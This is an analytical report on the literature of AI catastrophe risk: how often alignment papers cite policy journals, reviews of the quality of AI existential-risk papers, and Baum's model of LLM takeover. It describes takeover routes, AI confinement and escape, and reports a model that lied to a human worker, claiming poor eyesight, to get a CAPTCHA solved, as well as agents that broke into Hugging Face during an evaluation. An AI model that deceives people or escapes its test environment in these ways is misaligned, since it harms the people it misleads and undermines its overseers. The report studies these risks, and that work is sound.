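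The study can miss alignment research in the same way. A paper on reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, may bear directly on whether AI could cause a catastrophe and still use neither phrase. If it cited five articles from *Futures*, the study would not count those citations. The 1,105 documents can therefore show how papers in the catastrophe literature are connected to each other, but not how often technical work cites that literature.

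### Policy journals in three alignment reference lists

The reference lists of alignment papers are a more direct test. The figures below come from an original hand count of three such lists, not from a published study.

The oldest is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues described five research problems about accidents in machine learning systems. *AI Alignment* (2023), by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, is a long survey, which they later updated with papers from 2024. Its count covers entries 11 to 454, which run roughly alphabetically to the letter M. The third, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

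| Reference list | Entries counted | From the six policy journals | Share | Posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 170 | 0 | 0% | at least 1 |
| *AI Alignment* | 444 | 2 | 0.5% | at least 19 |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | about 680 | 3 | 0.4% | at least 8 |

All five entries come from *AI & Society* and *Global Policy*. *Futures*, *Foresight*, *Risk Analysis* and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* do not appear in any of the three.

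Two of the five entries are "Racing to the precipice" (*AI & Society*, 2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which appears in both of the later lists. It presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build advanced AI, each of which can go faster by taking less care over safety. Ji and colleagues also cite Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, from *Global Policy*. Google DeepMind's researchers cite his later article in the same journal, "The vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019), on the possibility that some future invention will destroy civilisation unless governments become much better at preventing it. The remaining entry, from *AI & Society*, reviews research on discrimination by lending algorithms and is not about catastrophe. Any of these citations may be only a passing mention.

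Bostrom wrote or co-wrote all the catastrophe papers. Baum, who along with Denkenberger is the field's most prolific author, isn't the first author of any counted entry, although he has published repeatedly in *AI & Society*. Alignment researchers knew Bostrom from *Superintelligence* and might have cited these papers wherever he had published them, so it is hard to credit the journals even for the few citations they got.

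More surprisingly, Ji and colleagues cite at least 19 unrefereed forum posts (last column of the table), compared with two policy journal papers. So a lack of technical review can't be why alignment researchers rarely cite the policy journals. They seem happy to cite unrefereed writing about the problems they study, probably because they can check it themselves.

These researchers do know the argument for existential risk, but it reached them mostly through books, preprints and the forums. Of the four titles in Google DeepMind's list that contain the word "existential", one is Ord's *The Precipice* and three are arXiv preprints. Jehn and colleagues name 22 works in their description of the AI cluster. Google DeepMind's researchers cite two of them, "Racing to the precipice" and a 2020 preprint by Andrew Critch and David Krueger on research that could reduce the risk of human extinction. Ji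 and colleagues cite the same two.

*AI Alignment* cites four papers from the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, which Muehlhauser had recommended in 2011 as a realistic place to publish. That is twice as many as it cites from the six policy journals combined, though with numbers this small, one or two more references would change the comparison. One of the four is Bostrom's "The superintelligent will" (2012), about the goals an advanced AI might have and the means it would use to reach them.

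### Influence without journal citations

By 2016, people who worried about AI catastrophe already had some influence on technical research, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* shows fairly clearly how that influence reached researchers. Its section on related efforts describes a "Futurist Community" of academics and non-profits concerned about superintelligent AI. Amodei and his co-authors call part of this community's work more philosophical than their own and say it had not focused much on modern machine learning, whereas they wanted problems that researchers could study by experiment.

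They cite eleven works by this community, none of them a journal article. Two are *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The other nine are preprints, technical reports, and workshop and conference papers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.

In the acknowledgements, Amodei and his co-authors thank Ord for helpful discussions, along with Nick Beckstead, whom Muehlhauser had named as someone recruited by Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. Paul Christiano, one of the six authors, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute. The acknowledgements also say that blog posts by Christiano and another co-author, Jacob Steinhardt, inspired parts of the paper. A database that tracks journal citations would miss nearly all of these connections. The zero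 in the table is therefore good evidence that the policy journals contributed little to this paper, but not that the people behind the catastrophe argument contributed little.

The count can also miss citations, because researchers often cite a preprint or working paper even after a journal has published it. The 2016 list includes the 2013 working paper with Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimate of how many jobs computers could take over. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published the article in 2017, so a later author might have cited the journal version. The second half of the list in *AI Alignment* could also contain a few more papers from the six journals, for example by Kaj Sotala or Roman Yampolskiy, who both write about AI risk. On the other hand, surveys and research plans cite widely, and a typical paper that tests one training method probably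 cites the policy journals even less. The newest list dates from April 2025, so the count does not cover any change since then.

### Safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied a related divide in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. In their terms, safety researchers work on robustness, alignment and long-term risk, while ethics researchers work on fairness, accountability and the harm AI already does. Both groups publish at the large machine learning conferences.

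Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers. About 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% matched only ethics keywords and 9.5% matched both. They also looked at who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper in the set.

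They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two people from the same camp. Their figures imply that out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers and 17 were between one of each. This fits their separate finding that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, since 47 is roughly 73.5% of the 64 collaborations that involved a safety researcher. If every researcher had kept the same number of collaborations but picked partners at random, about 51 of the 100 would have been within a camp, and a gap this large would almost never arise by chance.

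The few links between the camps also depend on a small number of people. Five percent of papers account for more than 85% of these links. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within a camp rose from 83.1% to 89.7%.

The headline figure may exaggerate the divide, though. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% matched keywords from both lists. The 47, 36 and 17 already add up to 100, so these people can't be a separate group. The calculation must have either left them out or assigned each to a camp, and either could make the division look sharper than it is. The safety camp is also much broader than the people who worry about extinction, since it includes work on ordinary robustness.

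Roytburg and Miller left out journals, and they measured co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy sign of how researchers respond to each other's work. Their results therefore can't show whether anyone reads *Futures*, but they can show that a shared venue doesn't guarantee contact. Safety and ethics researchers submit to the same conferences, where the same pool of referees can review both, but rarely write together. An author who had sent an AI catastrophe paper to NeurIPS instead of *Foresight* might have found more technical readers, though not necessarily.

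Roytburg and Miller trace the divide to two disagreements. Some ethics researchers think speculation about future catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Engineers find that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a system. The engineers' complaint could also apply to policy journals. Someone who trains models can't do much with even a good proposal for an international treaty, and so has little reason to cite it.

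### How many citations should there be?

Critics who infer isolation from a 0.4% share assume that a healthy share would be higher. That assumption may be wrong, because technical papers in any field may seldom cite policy papers.

Climate science would make a good comparison because it also has high stakes, a large technical literature and a separate policy literature. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) puts the two in different volumes, with one working group reporting on the physical science and another on how to cut emissions. Someone could calculate the share of references in the physical science volume that come from journals such as *Climate Policy*. It is probably small, since a specialist in cloud formation has little use for a paper on carbon taxes. The AI figure would look ordinary if that share were also about 0.4%, but like neglect if it were 5%. Without such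 a number, we can conclude from the count that alignment researchers rarely cite the policy journals, but not that they do so unusually rarely.

Roytburg and Miller's study has a similar gap. They compared the real network with random ones, a test that would make almost any two specialties look divided. Computer vision and translation researchers probably co-author mostly within their own specialty, but nobody calls this a schism. Running the same calculation on several pairs of specialties would show whether safety and ethics are unusually far apart.

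The low share is also partly due to how small the catastrophe literature is. The twelve conferences published more than 100,000 papers in about five years, while Jehn and colleagues found 1,105 relevant documents on every kind of global catastrophe, in all venues and all years. Suppose that 200 of those documents appeared in the six policy journals (an invented figure). If Google DeepMind's researchers had picked their 680 or so references at random from these 200 and the conference papers, we would expect about 1.3 to come from the policy journals (680 × 200/102,529). They cited two catastrophe papers from those journals, so by this crude standard they did not neglect them. But they were writing about severe harm from AGI, which is much closer to those journals' subject than the average conference paper is. A fair baseline would therefore be higher than 1.3, though it is hard to say by how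 much.

The same reference list shows that technical authors do turn to other disciplines when they need something from them, so never looking beyond their own field can't be their excuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites at least eight articles from economics journals, many of them about growth and productivity, and five working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Economics should get more citations than the study of global catastrophes, though, because it is a far larger field.

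Whether alignment researchers should need something from a policy journal depends on the paper. They could ignore a paper that proposes an international AI agency for the same reason that a cloud physicist ignores carbon taxes. The comparison with climate science works badly, though, for a paper which argues that advanced AI systems will deceive their developers or resist being switched off, because those claims are about the alignment researchers' own subject. If a policy journal had published a good argument for one of them, alignment researchers would have had reason to cite it. None of the three catastrophe papers in the lists makes such a claim. "Racing to the precipice" is about competition between developers, and Bostrom's two *Global Policy* articles are about the value of preventing extinction and the danger of new inventions in general.

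## Reviews that judged the quality of the published papers

Critics suspect that the policy journals accepted speculative papers after little technical review. Several groups of researchers have assessed the quality of the published papers, and most were disappointed.

### An unflattering review of 81 papers

The largest such review is *AI going rogue?*, which Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) published in *AI and Ethics*. They work in Fribourg and Karlsruhe and use methods from technology assessment, the study of how new technologies may affect society. Germany's research ministry funded the work through a project on whether uncontrollable AI is an existential risk, according to the record of the 2025 preprint.

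On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for publications that combined AI with a phrase such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned rogue or uncontrolled AI. Scopus returned 159 records and Web of Science 74. After removing 45 duplicates, they had 188. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts, then dropped 29 that did not fit the criteria when read in full. At least two of the three authors read each of the remaining 81 papers and filled in a coding sheet.

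They chose these databases because they expected the strict indexing standards to ensure rigorous scrutiny, including of the quality of argument. That makes the review a reasonable test of what supporters of publication hoped for. If peer review in respectable outlets filters out weak arguments about AI catastrophe, the arguments in these 81 papers should be good.

Bareis and colleagues criticized the quality of the papers. In their view, the papers define AGI badly and move from discussing AI to discussing AGI without explaining how one would become the other. A "considerable proportion" bring in consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, and some assume that machines will eventually become conscious. In one paper, AI develops motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality.

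Bareis and colleagues also object to the papers' numerical forecasts, which they think make an author look like an expert on events that nobody can calculate. Several papers repeat an expert survey's estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Alexey Turchin, writing in *Futures*, put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5%. Leonard Dung argued in *AI & Society* that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest.

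Their last complaint is that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment and politics that AI development depends on. Most assume that an AI system will keep getting more capable. The reviewers conclude that AI existential risks are closer to "wishful worries" than to dangers that policymakers should put first.

The complaint that some authors never define AGI is hard to dispute, because without a definition nobody can check whether a particular system is AGI or whether a prediction about its arrival has failed. The complaint about consciousness is more debatable. Bareis and colleagues blame functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Many philosophers hold this view, and the reviewers describe the debate as unresolved, so a competent referee could accept a paper that relies on it. One of the papers they list is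 about how to deal with the possible suffering of AI systems, so its author could hardly have avoided discussing sentience.

The argument for catastrophe does not depend on machines being conscious. A system that gathers power because power helps with its goal is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. Authors who assume consciousness add a weak and unnecessary premise.

A bigger problem is that the review gives no figures for its findings. Bareis and colleagues write of "many" papers, "a small number" and "almost no contribution", so a reader can't tell whether 15 or 60 of the 81 assume that machines will be conscious. They also don't report how often two readers of the same paper disagreed. Their evidence for claims about a sudden leap to AGI includes two texts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one written with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky's own institute published both without peer review.

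The search may also explain part of the gap on chips and politics. Someone who writes about which companies own the data centres has little reason to use the phrase "human extinction", so the search would miss the paper. Bareis and colleagues suggest that critics publish outside the two databases. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), a summary on the website of a Fribourg research institute, goes further and reports a "complete lack of interdisciplinarity" in the sample. But the review itself discusses several critics from the sample, including David Thorstad, who attacked the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence, and an author who compared uncontrolled AI to corporate capitalism.

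*AI and Ethics* is also peer-reviewed, but its referees missed a mistake that a machine learning researcher would probably have noticed. In their critique of the poor quality of other papers, Bareis and colleagues list famous wins by computers over people and credit the victory at Go to "Aleph Alpha", a German company that builds language models. The program that won was Google DeepMind's AlphaGo. The mistake doesn't harm their argument, but it shows how easily a small technical error can get past referees with other expertise.

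### How much of this came from the policy journals?

Bareis and colleagues judged the papers as a group and did not compare journals. They deposited the complete list separately, as *Full list of literature corpus* (2025), and counting its entries would give the exact shares. The article's reference list gives a rougher picture because it includes fewer than half of the 81 and does not mark which entries these are. A hand count for this report found 37 scholarly works on AI risk in the reference list that were published before the search, though a few may be background reading.

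Eight of the 37 come from the six policy journals: six from *AI & Society*, Turchin's article from *Futures*, and Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* from *Global Policy*. None came from *Foresight*, *Risk Analysis* or *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Philosophy and ethics outlets such as *Synthese* published 11, and computing outlets such as the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published 12. If these 37 are typical, the policy journals published about a fifth of the literature that Bareis and colleagues found weak.

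The share of examples from policy journals differs by complaint. The reviewers cite nine works for bringing in mental states, and only one is from a policy journal. They cite ten for making or repeating predictions about dates or probabilities, and five are from policy journals, including four from *AI & Society*. The reviewers happened to pick these examples, so the numbers are only suggestive. Still, it would make sense for policy journals to be most lenient about forecasts, since making forecasts is futures researchers' job.

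An earlier review allows the same kind of count. For *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) searched Scopus, Web of Science and the Association for Computing Machinery database on 26 August 2020. They found 136 records, including 39 duplicates. They excluded 80 of the remaining 97 based on titles and abstracts, and six more after reading them in full. Adding five papers from the bibliographies brought the total to 16.

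Sixteen papers is very few for a danger to all of humanity, and McLean and colleagues were not much more satisfied with them than Bareis and colleagues were with the papers they reviewed. Eight of the 16 were philosophical discussions, five used some form of modelling, two assessed existing standards or laws, and one was a survey. The papers used at least seven different names for AI at or above human level, and only three specified what the AGI would do.

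McLean and colleagues, who study safety in complex systems, consider this last gap serious. The usual methods of risk assessment start from a description of the system's tasks and goals. An engineer assessing an AI that plans hospital treatment can ask which drugs it may order, who approves its decisions and what happens if it misreads a record. The engineer cannot ask such specific questions about an "AGI" whose tasks and goals are not described.

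| Where the work appeared | AI risk works cited by Bareis and colleagues | Works reviewed by McLean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The six policy journals | 8 | 3 |
| Philosophy and ethics | 11 | 3 |
| Computing and AI | 12 | 4 |
| Elsewhere | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 37 | 16 |

The policy journals do rather well by the standards of McLean and colleagues. None of the three papers published in them is among the eight philosophical discussions. In *AI & Society*, one author tested the international standard for risk management against a malicious AI, and two others built a mathematical model of a race to develop AGI. The paper in *Foresight* used Bayesian modelling. The philosophical discussions appeared in journals such as *Minds and Machines*, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and *Informatica*. Three papers are too few to show that the policy journals were stricter than the others, but they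 give little support to the claim that standards there were lower.

Both groups of reviewers complain about undefined terms, even though they disagree about AGI. McLean and colleagues assumed that AGI will be created and called for urgent work on its risks. Bareis and colleagues doubt the whole idea and want attention to return to present harms. The shared complaint therefore probably doesn't come from either group's attitude to AI.

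### Probabilities without a method

Criticism of the field's estimates began long before 2026, and much of it appeared in the policy journals. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) wrote in *Risk Analysis* that no existing estimate of the risk of human extinction rested on a rigorous method. Bruce Tonn worked in the field himself, and in 2015 he and Seth Baum edited a special issue of *Futures* on catastrophic threats.

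*Futures* then published a longer critique, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, in which Beard, Rowe and Fox (2019) collected 66 sources that estimate the likelihood of some catastrophe, from asteroids to pandemics. They sorted the methods into ten kinds and rated each from "very low" to "high" on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for a small research group, and usefulness of the results. The ratings are their own informal judgements.

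About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. One group had modelled AI catastrophe with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, but still took the probabilities from expert judgement. Beard and colleagues rated an individual's opinion "very low" for its handling of uncertainty. They rated surveys of experts a little higher, although most surveys on AI were run with little attention to who took part or how uncertain the answers were.

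They point out that combining survey answers can also mislead. In an example with invented numbers, three experts each estimate the chance that anyone will build a superintelligence and the chance that it would then kill everyone.

| Expert | Chance of superintelligence | Chance of extinction if built | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| B | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 5% |
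| Median | 50% | 40% | 5% |

A writer who multiplies the two medians will report a 20% chance of extinction, but the median of the experts' own overall estimates is 5%. A referee who knows statistics could catch this error without knowing anything about AI.

Beard and colleagues were most bothered that researchers kept repeating poor estimates when better ones existed. Several sources cite a 2006 working paper for its estimate of extinction risk, although its author never published it and no copy is online. Beard and colleagues suspect that the main reason for this is concern for reputation, because a researcher who admits uncertainty looks less credible and one who explains the reasoning gives others a chance to find mistakes.

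Some of their examples come from outside futurism. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory influenza research would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Both estimates appeared in *mBio*, a microbiology journal whose editors can easily find expert referees. Evidently, expert review does not stop journals from publishing extremely uncertain estimates when there isn't enough data.

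Funding may affect the quality of these papers, as well as refereeing. The more rigorous methods, such as adapting the large computer models that climate scientists use, need skills and staff that small institutes lack. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to Beard and colleagues that also appeared in *Futures*, Baum (2020) agrees that better analyses will take large investments. He adds that an estimate should state how severe a catastrophe it covers, and that analysts should design their work to help with actual decisions. Introducing the reply for GCRI, he called their article excellent.

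*Futures* printed Turchin's speculative 5% estimate, then a critique of how the field makes such estimates, then a reply to the critique. This exchange suggests that the journal did not simply approve whatever existential risk researchers sent it. It doesn't prove that Turchin's referees were strict, since a journal with low standards could also publish both sides of an argument. But readers of *Futures* did have access to the criticism.

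### Neglect of established risk assessment

The most sweeping critique, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), came from inside the field. It attacked the way researchers study existential risk. At the time, Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The paper began as a preprint, and Beard and Hobson later included it in *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

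Cremer and Kemp argue that the field ignores what other specialists have learned about assessing risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change treats a risk as a combination of a hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability, and the dangers of the response. A flood is a hazard, but the number of deaths depends on how many people live near the river, how sturdy their houses are and whether an evacuation goes wrong. The best-known works on existential risk instead consider whether each of a handful of hazards, such as AGI or an engineered virus, could kill everyone.

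They think this way of working favours AI for a bad reason. Researchers have a lot of data on climate change, which limits what anyone can plausibly claim about it. There is much less evidence about a machine that nobody has built, so a writer can tell a complete story about how it would cause extinction, and critics cannot yet rule the story out.

They also object to definitions of existential risk based on threats to humanity's "potential", because a researcher must first decide what that potential is and how much of it must be lost. Two careful people with different values could apply the same definition and list different risks.

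Cremer and Kemp take their example of misplaced precision from Bostrom's article in *Global Policy*, which uses expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. As they present it, Bostrom gives a 1% chance to a future with 10⁵⁴ people and calculates that lowering existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. They reply that such calculations are least reliable when the probabilities are tiny and unknown, as they are here.

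The arithmetic is wrong as well. A 1% chance of 10⁵⁴ people is worth 10⁵² lives. The reduction in risk is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰, so the answer should be 10³² lives. The published figure, a hundred billion times a billion, is only 10²⁰. (Bostrom's 10⁵⁴ counts years of simulated life, not people. At a hundred years per life, the answer is still 10³⁰.) The mistake understates his case, and adding "at least" would fix it. But this is one of the most famous passages in the literature, any referee could have checked the arithmetic by hand, and Cremer and Kemp repeat the figure without comment.

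Most of the works they criticize are books, especially *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, and journal referees did not review those. *Futures* had already published two papers of the kind they wanted. In 2018, Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues proposed studying vulnerability and exposure alongside hazards, and Shahar Avin and colleagues proposed classifying catastrophes by the critical systems they threaten and how they spread.

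Few people took up these ideas. According to Cremer and Kemp, Google Scholar showed 24 citations for Liu's paper in May 2021 and 1,046 for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined. Bostrom's papers had been available for much longer, but each had still collected about five times as many citations per year as Liu's. In this case the journal published the better method, but authors in the field preferred the older one.

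### Was light refereeing the cause?

None of these reviewers saw the referees' reports or the first drafts of the papers they judged. A vague paper may have been far vaguer when it was submitted, and the referees may have objected to a claim that the editor accepted anyway. Nobody can tell from the published papers how many worse ones the journals rejected.

The reviewers also did not compare the papers with similar work published elsewhere. McLean and colleagues excluded conference papers and preprints, though they acknowledged that computer scientists normally publish at conferences. If preprints on AI catastrophe are just as speculative as articles in *AI & Society*, the problem is the subject or its authors, and stricter journals would have done little more than reduce the number of papers.

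Some evidence suggests that these weaknesses come partly from the subject itself. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reframing AI loss of control* that academics, leading AI companies and governments all now discuss the danger of losing control of AI. They find that even people who write about it at length don't first establish what control is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports that the categories of catastrophic risk in broad overviews also seem to be chosen fairly subjectively. Both criticisms apply to much more than the policy journals, although neither paper compares different kinds of outlet.

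A proper comparison would not be difficult. Someone could take 40 papers on AI catastrophe from the policy journals and match each with a preprint and a conference paper on the same topic from the same year. Machine learning researchers and social scientists could then score all 120, with names and venues removed, for clear definitions, technical errors and support for the main claims. If the journal articles had more technical errors than the conference papers but better policy analysis, that would be good evidence for the critics' view of the referees.

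The scorers would have to come from both sides of the debate, because reviewers' own opinions affect what they count as a flaw. Bareis and colleagues set out to look for omissions and dramatic rhetoric, and they write about the politics of existential risk with obvious distaste. They even include the investor Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known opponents of the idea of existential risk from AI, among the people who moved it to the centre of US policymaking. McLean and colleagues lean the other way and hope that more peer-reviewed papers will make policymakers take AGI seriously.

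### Speculation that has since come true

Bareis and colleagues finished their search in September 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since. Some claims that a referee could fairly have called speculative then are now documented facts.

The review by McLean and colleagues includes two papers from 2012 about confining an advanced AI, one by Roman Yampolskiy and one by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. No AI system at the time could have escaped confinement, but keeping a system inside its test environment has since become a real problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

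Bareis and colleagues quote Dung's suggestion that a dangerous AI would have to outdo people in some strategically important areas, including hacking and science. The break-in makes the hacking part look much less speculative, although a single incident does not show that AI outdoes the best human hackers. The material limits that Bareis and colleagues wanted authors to discuss may still slow AI down, but they did not stop it from becoming capable of this break-in.

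The other claims the reviews criticized have gained much less support. The agents' conduct at Hugging Face can be explained without assuming they were conscious. We cannot tell from a break-in whether Turchin's estimate should have been 5% or 50%, and a break-in falls far short of the permanent loss of human control that Dung predicts by 2100. AI now helps develop AI, but not in the sudden, unstoppable explosion that some of the 81 papers describe.

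A prediction can come true without having been well argued, so the events of 2026 do not show that the referees did their job. Those events do show that being speculative is a poor reason, on its own, to reject a paper. An editor in 2012 who insisted on evidence from existing systems would have rejected both papers on confinement, which addressed a problem that AI companies now have. The referees could still have asked for defined terms and an explanation of what would count against the claims, since neither depends on the technology existing.

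## Individual papers, from submission to reception

Authors reveal part of a paper's history with editors and referees in drafts, acknowledgements and complaints, and journals print some of the dates. Three papers about catastrophe have left enough of a record to follow. They are not a representative sample, because one is among the most cited works in the field, another drew attention partly because one of its authors complained publicly about its rejections, and papers that authors abandon usually leave no record.

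### Bostrom in *Global Policy*

*Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity* (Bostrom, 2011) has nearly the same abstract as the article that *Global Policy* printed in February 2013. By then Bostrom had chosen a milder title, which sounds more like an item on a government's agenda.

Bostrom argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards probably won't wipe out humanity in the next hundred years, because we have survived them for hundreds of thousands. We have no such record with the dangers we are now creating. He expects most of the existential risk to come from future technologies, such as advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. He reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total risk this century at 10–20%, but concedes that these figures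 rely heavily on subjective judgement.

He also answers readers who trust a study that finds some disaster extremely unlikely. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the study puts the chance at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the study contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the study's estimate. When experts call a disaster very unlikely, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that they are wrong.

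To show how bad extinction would be, Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the war that kills everyone also prevents all later generations from living. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, and each life lasts a century, there are 10¹⁶ lives still to come. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred times as much as saving a million people. (This calculation is correct, unlike his more famous one with 10⁵⁴.)

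From this he derives "maxipok", a rule of thumb that people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He contrasts it with the older rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction completely, so the worst case is always extinction, and under the older rule we should all simply enjoy ourselves while we can.

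Bostrom describes three kinds of existential catastrophe besides extinction. Humanity might survive but stagnate forever, develop advanced technology and use it badly, or use it well for a while and then ruin everything. One of his examples of bad use is a future in which machines that are not conscious have replaced people, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth.

That example is about as close as the core argument comes to AI, and it doesn't cover how an AI system would work. Most of the claims concern ethics, probability and priorities, which suited a policy journal's referees, although they missed the faulty sum. Bostrom also used the format well, listing six policy implications below the abstract. One was that the most cost-effective step might be to fund research on existential risks, the kind of research done at the institute he ran. He tied the argument to sustainability, an idea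 that governments already accepted. In his version, humanity should aim for a path that is likely to avoid catastrophe rather than a state it can remain in. Global Policy promoted the article with an interview about how academics and practitioners could begin to tackle these risks.

### Who cited Bostrom's article

RePEc, a free index, lists 38 works that cite *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by a hand count that excludes duplicates and two entries without titles. The list is partial because RePEc covers mainly economics, but it gives some idea of who took up the argument.

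Nine of the 38 papers appeared in *Global Policy* itself and two in *Risk Analysis*. The others come from journals such as *Climatic Change*, *Natural Hazards*, *Ecological Economics* and *Management Science*, and deal with climate change, sustainability, nuclear war, asteroids and attitudes to catastrophe. Baum wrote or co-wrote three. Only two titles mention AI or superintelligence. One is Bostrom's own 2017 article on openness in AI development, and the other appeared in an economics journal.

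Researchers in other fields did pick up the concept. A group writing in *Climatic Change* in 2022 used it to ask what an existential risk from climate change would look like. Other citations are probably passing mentions, since the citing works include a study of co-authorship among Vietnamese social scientists and one of space tourism.

An economics index would list few machine learning papers, so their absence means little. Alignment researchers do know the article, since Ji and colleagues cite it in *AI Alignment*, but they had no technical use for it. The nine citations from *Global Policy* are the most likely sign that the venue mattered. An author with a paper on human extinction could now show the journal's editor that it had published one before.

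### Baum in *Risk Analysis*

*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) is a much harder test for a policy journal because it assesses actual AI systems. Baum asked whether large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could take over the world and kill everyone. *Risk Analysis* published the article online in 2024 and in its April 2025 issue. Baum considers LLMs arguably the first real systems to raise this fear, so analysts no longer have to work purely from theory. GCRI called this a historic change on its website.

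He uses "takeover catastrophe" to mean that AI systems gain control of the world, so that people can no longer switch them off, and then use that control in a way that ends in disaster. He describes two routes. In one, a single system rapidly becomes far more capable and seizes control. In the other, people gradually hand the economy over to many connected systems until the systems no longer need people.

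He then lists seven characteristics that AI might need and compares them with what researchers had observed in LLMs.

| Characteristic | What it would let an AI do | Baum's view of the LLMs of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Increase its own abilities, for example by rewriting its code or getting more computing power | Some self-improvement, but only at particular tasks such as coding problems |
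| Strategizing | Plan towards distant goals against intelligent opponents | Poor, even on basic tasks |
| Social manipulation | Get people to help it, knowingly or not | Substantial promise, limited by a tendency to make things up |
| Hacking | Exploit security flaws to escape control or seize computers | A useful tool for human hackers, apparently unable to run an attack alone |
| Technology research | Invent technologies that give it power over people | A tool for human scientists |
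| Economic productivity | Earn money, or run the economy without people | Substantial promise, but developers were losing money |
| Dangerous goals | Pursue something that leads it to take over, with catastrophic results | Unclear |

His evidence of weak planning includes a test of GPT-4, then one of the best models. Researchers asked it for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. It produced "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". The evidence for manipulation was stronger. A human worker whom a model had asked to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, asked if it was a robot. The model falsely replied that it was a person with poor eyesight.

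Baum combines the seven characteristics in one equation:

R = Pₜ(C1, …, C6) × Pₖ(C7)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe from a given AI system. Pₜ is the probability that the system could take over, which depends on the first six characteristics. Pₖ is the probability that, if it could, its goals would lead it to do so with catastrophic results. If a system had a 1% chance of being able to take over and a 50% chance of having goals that dangerous, the risk would be 0.5%. Those numbers are invented, because Baum thinks the theory is too uncertain to estimate real ones. He concludes only that Pₜ was low, perhaps very low, for the models of the time.

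### What Baum's referees could check

Baum thanks the editor Vicki Bier, two anonymous reviewers and Tony Barrett, with whom he had built an earlier model of AI catastrophe. Any risk analyst could check the equation and spot a mistake that is easy to make with it. Suppose two of ten future systems could take over, and four of the ten, including those two, have dangerous goals. Someone who multiplies the overall shares would conclude that 20% × 40%, or 8%, of the systems would take over. The right answer is 20%, because both of the systems that could take over have dangerous goals and would do so.

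Baum avoids this mistake by defining Pₖ as the probability for systems that are already able to take over. He also sees why ability and goals might be correlated, since a model that doesn't understand the outside world could neither take it over nor want to. One sentence in the July 2024 manuscript mistakenly calls Pₜ a function of the seventh characteristic, when he must mean Pₖ. Referees at a risk journal are well placed to catch this error.

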